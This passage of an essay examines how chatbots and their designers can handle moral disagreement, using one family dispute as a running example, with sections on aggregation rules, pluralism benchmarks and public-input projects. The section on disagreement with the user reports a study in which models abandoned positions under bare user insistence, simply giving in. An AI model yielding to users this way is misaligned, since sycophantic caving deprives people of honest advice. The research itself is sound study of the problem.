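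A compromise solution takes the raters' verdicts as input. The software could follow the majority and ignore Dana's money, or count half of it. Robinson quotes Baum's objection that a society has no single combined view, because the result depends on how its members' views are combined. Counting half the money may also be a policy that nobody thinks is right.

An epistemic solution treats the split as evidence about what is actually right. The simplest version turns the vote into a 60% chance that refusing is acceptable and a 40% chance that it is wrong. The system then picks the option with the best expected moral value, a rule known as maximising expected choiceworthiness. If wrongly refusing is a moral loss of 10 and paying needlessly is a loss of 2, then

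expected loss from refusing = 0.4 × 10 = 4

expected loss from paying = 0.6 × 2 = 1.2

The system therefore tells Dana to pay, although most people said she need not.

People disagree about how to interpret moral evidence. If each of the 100 raters independently had a 55% chance of being right, a 60–40 vote that refusing is acceptable would raise the odds of that view from even to (0.55/0.45)^20, or about 55 to 1. The expected losses would then be about 0.2 from refusing and 2.0 from paying, and the advice would reverse. The record doesn't show which interpretation is correct. Robinson also doubts that crowds are wise about morality, and compares such a vote to one on physics, which would produce only folk physics.

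Robinson concludes that designers should choose the approach with the least moral risk, meaning the chance of being morally wrong and how much would be lost as a result. Robinson accepts that this doesn't settle which approach is best in general, but it is some help in a particular case. Wrongly refusing a grant could end the brother's studies, while wrongly awarding one costs money, so the designers might ignore Dana's money when in doubt. That choice still depends on a moral judgement about which loss is worse.

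### What a chatbot can reply

When Dana asks a chatbot for advice, she makes the decision herself, so the chatbot doesn't always have to choose a side.

| Form of reply | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Set out the range | "Many people think adults should pay for their own education. Others think siblings should help if they can afford it." | Dana may want advice, and a weak view can look as strong as a good one |
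| Ask which perspective she wants | "Would it help to think about what you owe your family, or about what you want for yourself?" | She may pick the perspective that excuses her |
| Answer and state the dissent | "I think you may refuse, since you never promised. In a survey of 100 people, 40 disagreed." | The chatbot's own verdict may carry more weight than the dissent |

The third form seems best for someone who asks for a verdict, if the model has a stable one. A model whose verdict changes when the brother tells the story should set out the range instead. Asking for a perspective works better once Dana has seen what the perspectives are.

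*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a test called maximum equal approval for replies on controversial subjects. Researchers survey people on each side about whether the reply fairly includes their perspective. The best reply is approved by the same percentage of people on each side, and that percentage is as high as possible. Stray compares this to Wikipedia's policy of writing from a neutral point of view.

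If 90% of those who accept Dana's refusal approve of one reply but only 45% of the others do, that reply loses to one that 70% of each side approve of. The sides count equally, even though one has 60 people and the other 40. But the two parts of the definition can conflict. A third reply, with approval of 80% and 72%, is better for both sides than the 70–70 reply but less equal. Choosing it seems more sensible than insisting on exact equality.

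A bland statement that everyone can endorse could still do badly on this test, because someone who thinks Dana is doing wrong could say it leaves out their view. The test also requires someone to decide what counts as a side. A reply that ignores the three people who reject the question can pass only if they don't count as one.

### Disagreement with the user

A chatbot can give a balanced first reply and abandon it as soon as the user objects. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that this matters more than how many views a model can produce. If Dana and her brother disagree and a chatbot agrees with each of them, its answers look diverse overall, but it shows neither of them the opposing view.

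They want a chatbot to say that its view is one of several, point out when a user's view conflicts with other reasonable ones, and change its position only for a reason. If Dana replies "You're wrong, just tell me I can refuse", the chatbot should keep its position, but if she adds that she paid for her brother's first degree, it has a reason to reconsider.

To test this, they wrote 198 two-message prompts in which a user makes a claim involving values and then insists on it without offering new evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73.2% of its second replies. Independent coders judged that 18.4% of these revisions were based on reasons, that in 49.1% the model simply gave in, and that the rest were mixed. In 24.7% of first replies and 11.6% of second replies, the model acknowledged that its perspective was partial. On 100 of the prompts, GPT-4o moved towards the user's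 view 81.4% of the time, and in 62.3% of those revisions it simply gave in.

These models are no longer current, and the study's design makes the results look worse in some respects. The users offered no new reasons, so a model had good reason to change its answer only if it thought of one itself. A third of the claims were broadly correct, and a model that moved towards one of those was not at fault. The coders counted unclear cases as giving in, so the true rate could be lower than reported, although Vishwarupe and colleagues describe it as a lower bound. Still, both models held firm more often when facts could settle the claim, and they gave way most on interpersonal and professional questions like Dana's.

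### How many views replies cover

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured coverage most directly, in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. They recruited 1,208 people to match the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person answered three of 60 contested questions in their own words, rated how well eight models' replies represented their view, and voted on other people's answers. The researchers grouped participants by these votes, much as Polis does, and counted a group's view as covered if its members gave the reply an average rating of at least 4 out of 5.

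coverage = number of views covered / number of views found

On average, the models covered 39% of the views. Covering a single view would have scored about 17%, so there were roughly six views per question and a typical reply covered two or three. Even combined, the replies of all eight models would have left 31% of views uncovered. Weighting each view by its number of supporters raised average coverage to 48%. A reply that covered only the largest group's view would have averaged 52% on this measure, and only DeepSeek V3 beat that. The replies therefore often failed to satisfy even the largest group, perhaps because people who vote alike still want different things from a reply. All the models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, have since been superseded.

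In another study, readers also tended to see models with wider coverage as more politically slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality. Poole-Dayan and colleagues take this as a sign that coverage and neutrality are different qualities. That is plausible, but the comparison includes only seven models, and chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong more than a third of the time.

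Training can make models cover more perspectives, at least on automatic tests. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) rewarded small models for matching more of the perspectives on a reference list and for not repeating themselves. Each sentence could match only one perspective, so a vague one couldn't earn credit for several. One model with 3 billion parameters scored 27.2 before training, when asked for several perspectives, and 46.7 after training, without being asked. But language models generated the reference perspectives, which people then reviewed, so a higher score doesn't show that the public would feel better represented.

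The reward also has no direct penalty for inventing a perspective that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting validity alongside coverage:

validity = number of generated views that people hold / number of generated views

If people hold five positions on Dana and a reply lists eight, four of which match, its coverage is 0.8 but its validity is 0.5.

Few studies measure any of this. In their October 2026 survey, Wu and Bodhwani classified 29 papers by the kind of pluralism they tested and whose views they used. Some papers fell into more than one category, giving 38 entries, of which only four concerned coverage of a range of views. Besides the two studies above, these were PluralEval, which compares replies with opinions from online discussions, and *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), which compares model output with individual human responses. None of the four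 measured coverage separately by country or social group. This gap is important because a reply could cover most American views of Dana and leave out the most common view in another country. One person coded each paper, and Wu and Bodhwani don't claim that the survey is complete.

### Voting rules that choose differently

When a company needs one rule for its chatbot, it has to combine people's views. Suppose each side rates three possible pieces of advice from 0 to 10.

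| Advice to Dana | The 60 who accept her refusal | The 40 who do not | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| She may refuse | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| She should pay | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| She should offer a loan | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Majority rule selects "she may refuse", the first choice of 60 people. A rule that protects the worst-off group selects the loan because neither side rates it below 6, even though it is nobody's first choice.

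The result of the second rule depends heavily on how people are grouped. Suppose three of the 40 believe that family money belongs to the whole family. They rate refusing and lending 0, since a brother can't borrow what is already his, and they rate paying 10. If they count as a separate group, the lowest ratings become 0 for refusing, 0 for lending and 1 for paying. The rule now selects "she should pay", which 60 people rate 1 out of 10.

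A proportional rule selects several statements instead of one. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to draft the statements and predict how each person would rate them. To choose five statements for 100 people, software looks for a statement that some group of 20 would strongly support, assigns it to them, and repeats the process with the people who remain. If the predictions are accurate, no group of 20 with a strongly shared view goes unrepresented. In a trial about how far chatbots should personalise their answers, 93 of 100 participants felt mostly or perfectly represented by the five statements.

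In Dana's case, this would probably produce three statements that defend her refusal and two that criticise it. The loan might not appear, and a list this short would not guarantee a place to a group of three. The proportional score for Polis statements has the same limitation. Proportional selection suits a report or a reply that sets out the range of views, but the grant software would still need another rule to make its decision.

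*Are You the A-hole?* (Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues, 2026) tries to weigh reasons instead of votes. The researchers took 600 divisive posts from the Reddit forum that supplied the brother question. They used GPT-5.1 to record whether each comment attributed harm, intent, empathy or apology to the writer, and to score the quality of its reasoning. Software then looked for the answers that conflicted least with the comments, giving more weight to well-reasoned comments. The method's verdicts differed from the forum's in 62% of cases, and human evaluators agreed with the method 86% of the time. The forum's official verdict is whatever the most upvoted comment says, so the 62% doesn't show how often the method would differ from a count of all the comments.

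The method is also closer to voting than it sounds. The published procedure doesn't link the four questions, so the answer to each is whichever has more weight behind it. A comment's weight can range from 2 to 50, so one comment can count as much as 25 others because a language model rated its reasoning highly. Fixed rules then turn the answers into a verdict. Under one rule, someone who causes unjustified harm on purpose is at fault. Dana refused on purpose, so the verdict depends on whether her refusal is an unjustified harm, which is what people originally disagreed about.

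### Public input at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two AI companies have asked the public how their models should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to use the Polis software to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and that the software found two opinion groups.

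The team kept principles that had support in both groups and left out those that divided the groups. One omitted statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. About half of the resulting "public constitution" overlapped with the one Anthropic had written. The team trained one model on each constitution. The two models were about equally capable, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes.

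The project therefore acted on the agreement in its record and set the disagreement aside. If people had voted on whether siblings must pay for each other's education, neither answer would have become a principle. A chatbot trained on the result would still have to answer Dana, and its answer would come from the rest of its training. Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that nobody has directly tested whether the method makes a model represent more views.

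OpenAI published a similar exercise, called collective alignment, in August 2025. It asked over 1,000 people in various countries to rank possible replies to sensitive prompts and explain their choices. The company compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and proposed changes based on the differences. It adopted some of them and declined or postponed others, including proposals to allow political content tailored to individuals and sexual content for consenting adults. Critics can dispute these specific decisions, but participants had no vote on them.

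Schuster and Kilov argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) that when people reasonably disagree, crowdsourcing, RLHF and written constitutions provide neither enough reason to think a controversial answer is right nor enough political legitimacy to impose it. The legitimacy objection is hard to answer for either project, because each company chose the participants, the questions and the method of turning votes into rules.

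### Harmful views, false balance and who sets the limits

Critics may worry that recording every view makes harmful ones respectable. Some of the 40 might say that Dana should pay because daughters exist to serve their brothers. Deleting that reason would make the minority look more humane than it is, and hide how common the belief is from anyone who wants to oppose it. Recording it doesn't oblige a chatbot to recommend it. Wu and Bodhwani also distinguish learning what people believe from deciding how to act on it. The worry is stronger for a chatbot's replies, because listing the belief beside the others does give it some standing. A developer could exclude such views from the chatbot's advice because they deny people equal rights, and still have it describe them when a user asks what people think.

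Balance can also mislead when the facts are settled. If arithmetic shows that Dana's brother would need twenty years to repay a loan, a reply shouldn't present "five years" as another perspective. Maximum equal approval could encourage this, because people who believe the wrong figure may feel that a correction treats their side unfairly, and a vaguer reply would then win more equal approval. Stray rejects the kind of neutrality that requires never changing anyone's mind, because a model trained that way would have to hide good arguments. He cites an experiment in which talking to chatbots moved people towards voting for Joe Biden, and says that the shift alone doesn't prove bias, because whether the chatbots were biased depends on how they persuaded people. It makes sense to correct the facts first and then seek balance on the moral question that remains. Somebody still has to decide which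 facts are settled, and this approach won't satisfy people who dispute that decision.

The hardest objection is that whoever sets the limits decides the outcome. A developer who includes only views held by at least 5% of people leaves out the three who reject the question about Dana, while a 2% threshold includes them. Vishwarupe and colleagues admit that their own test has this problem, because a researcher's idea of a good reason may exclude lived experience or Indigenous traditions of knowledge. Publishing a threshold is better than hiding it, but doesn't make it fair. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest scoring the same conversations under several stated standards and reporting how far the results differ. A developer could likewise publish what the chatbot would tell Dana under each of the rules above, and explain why it chose one of them.
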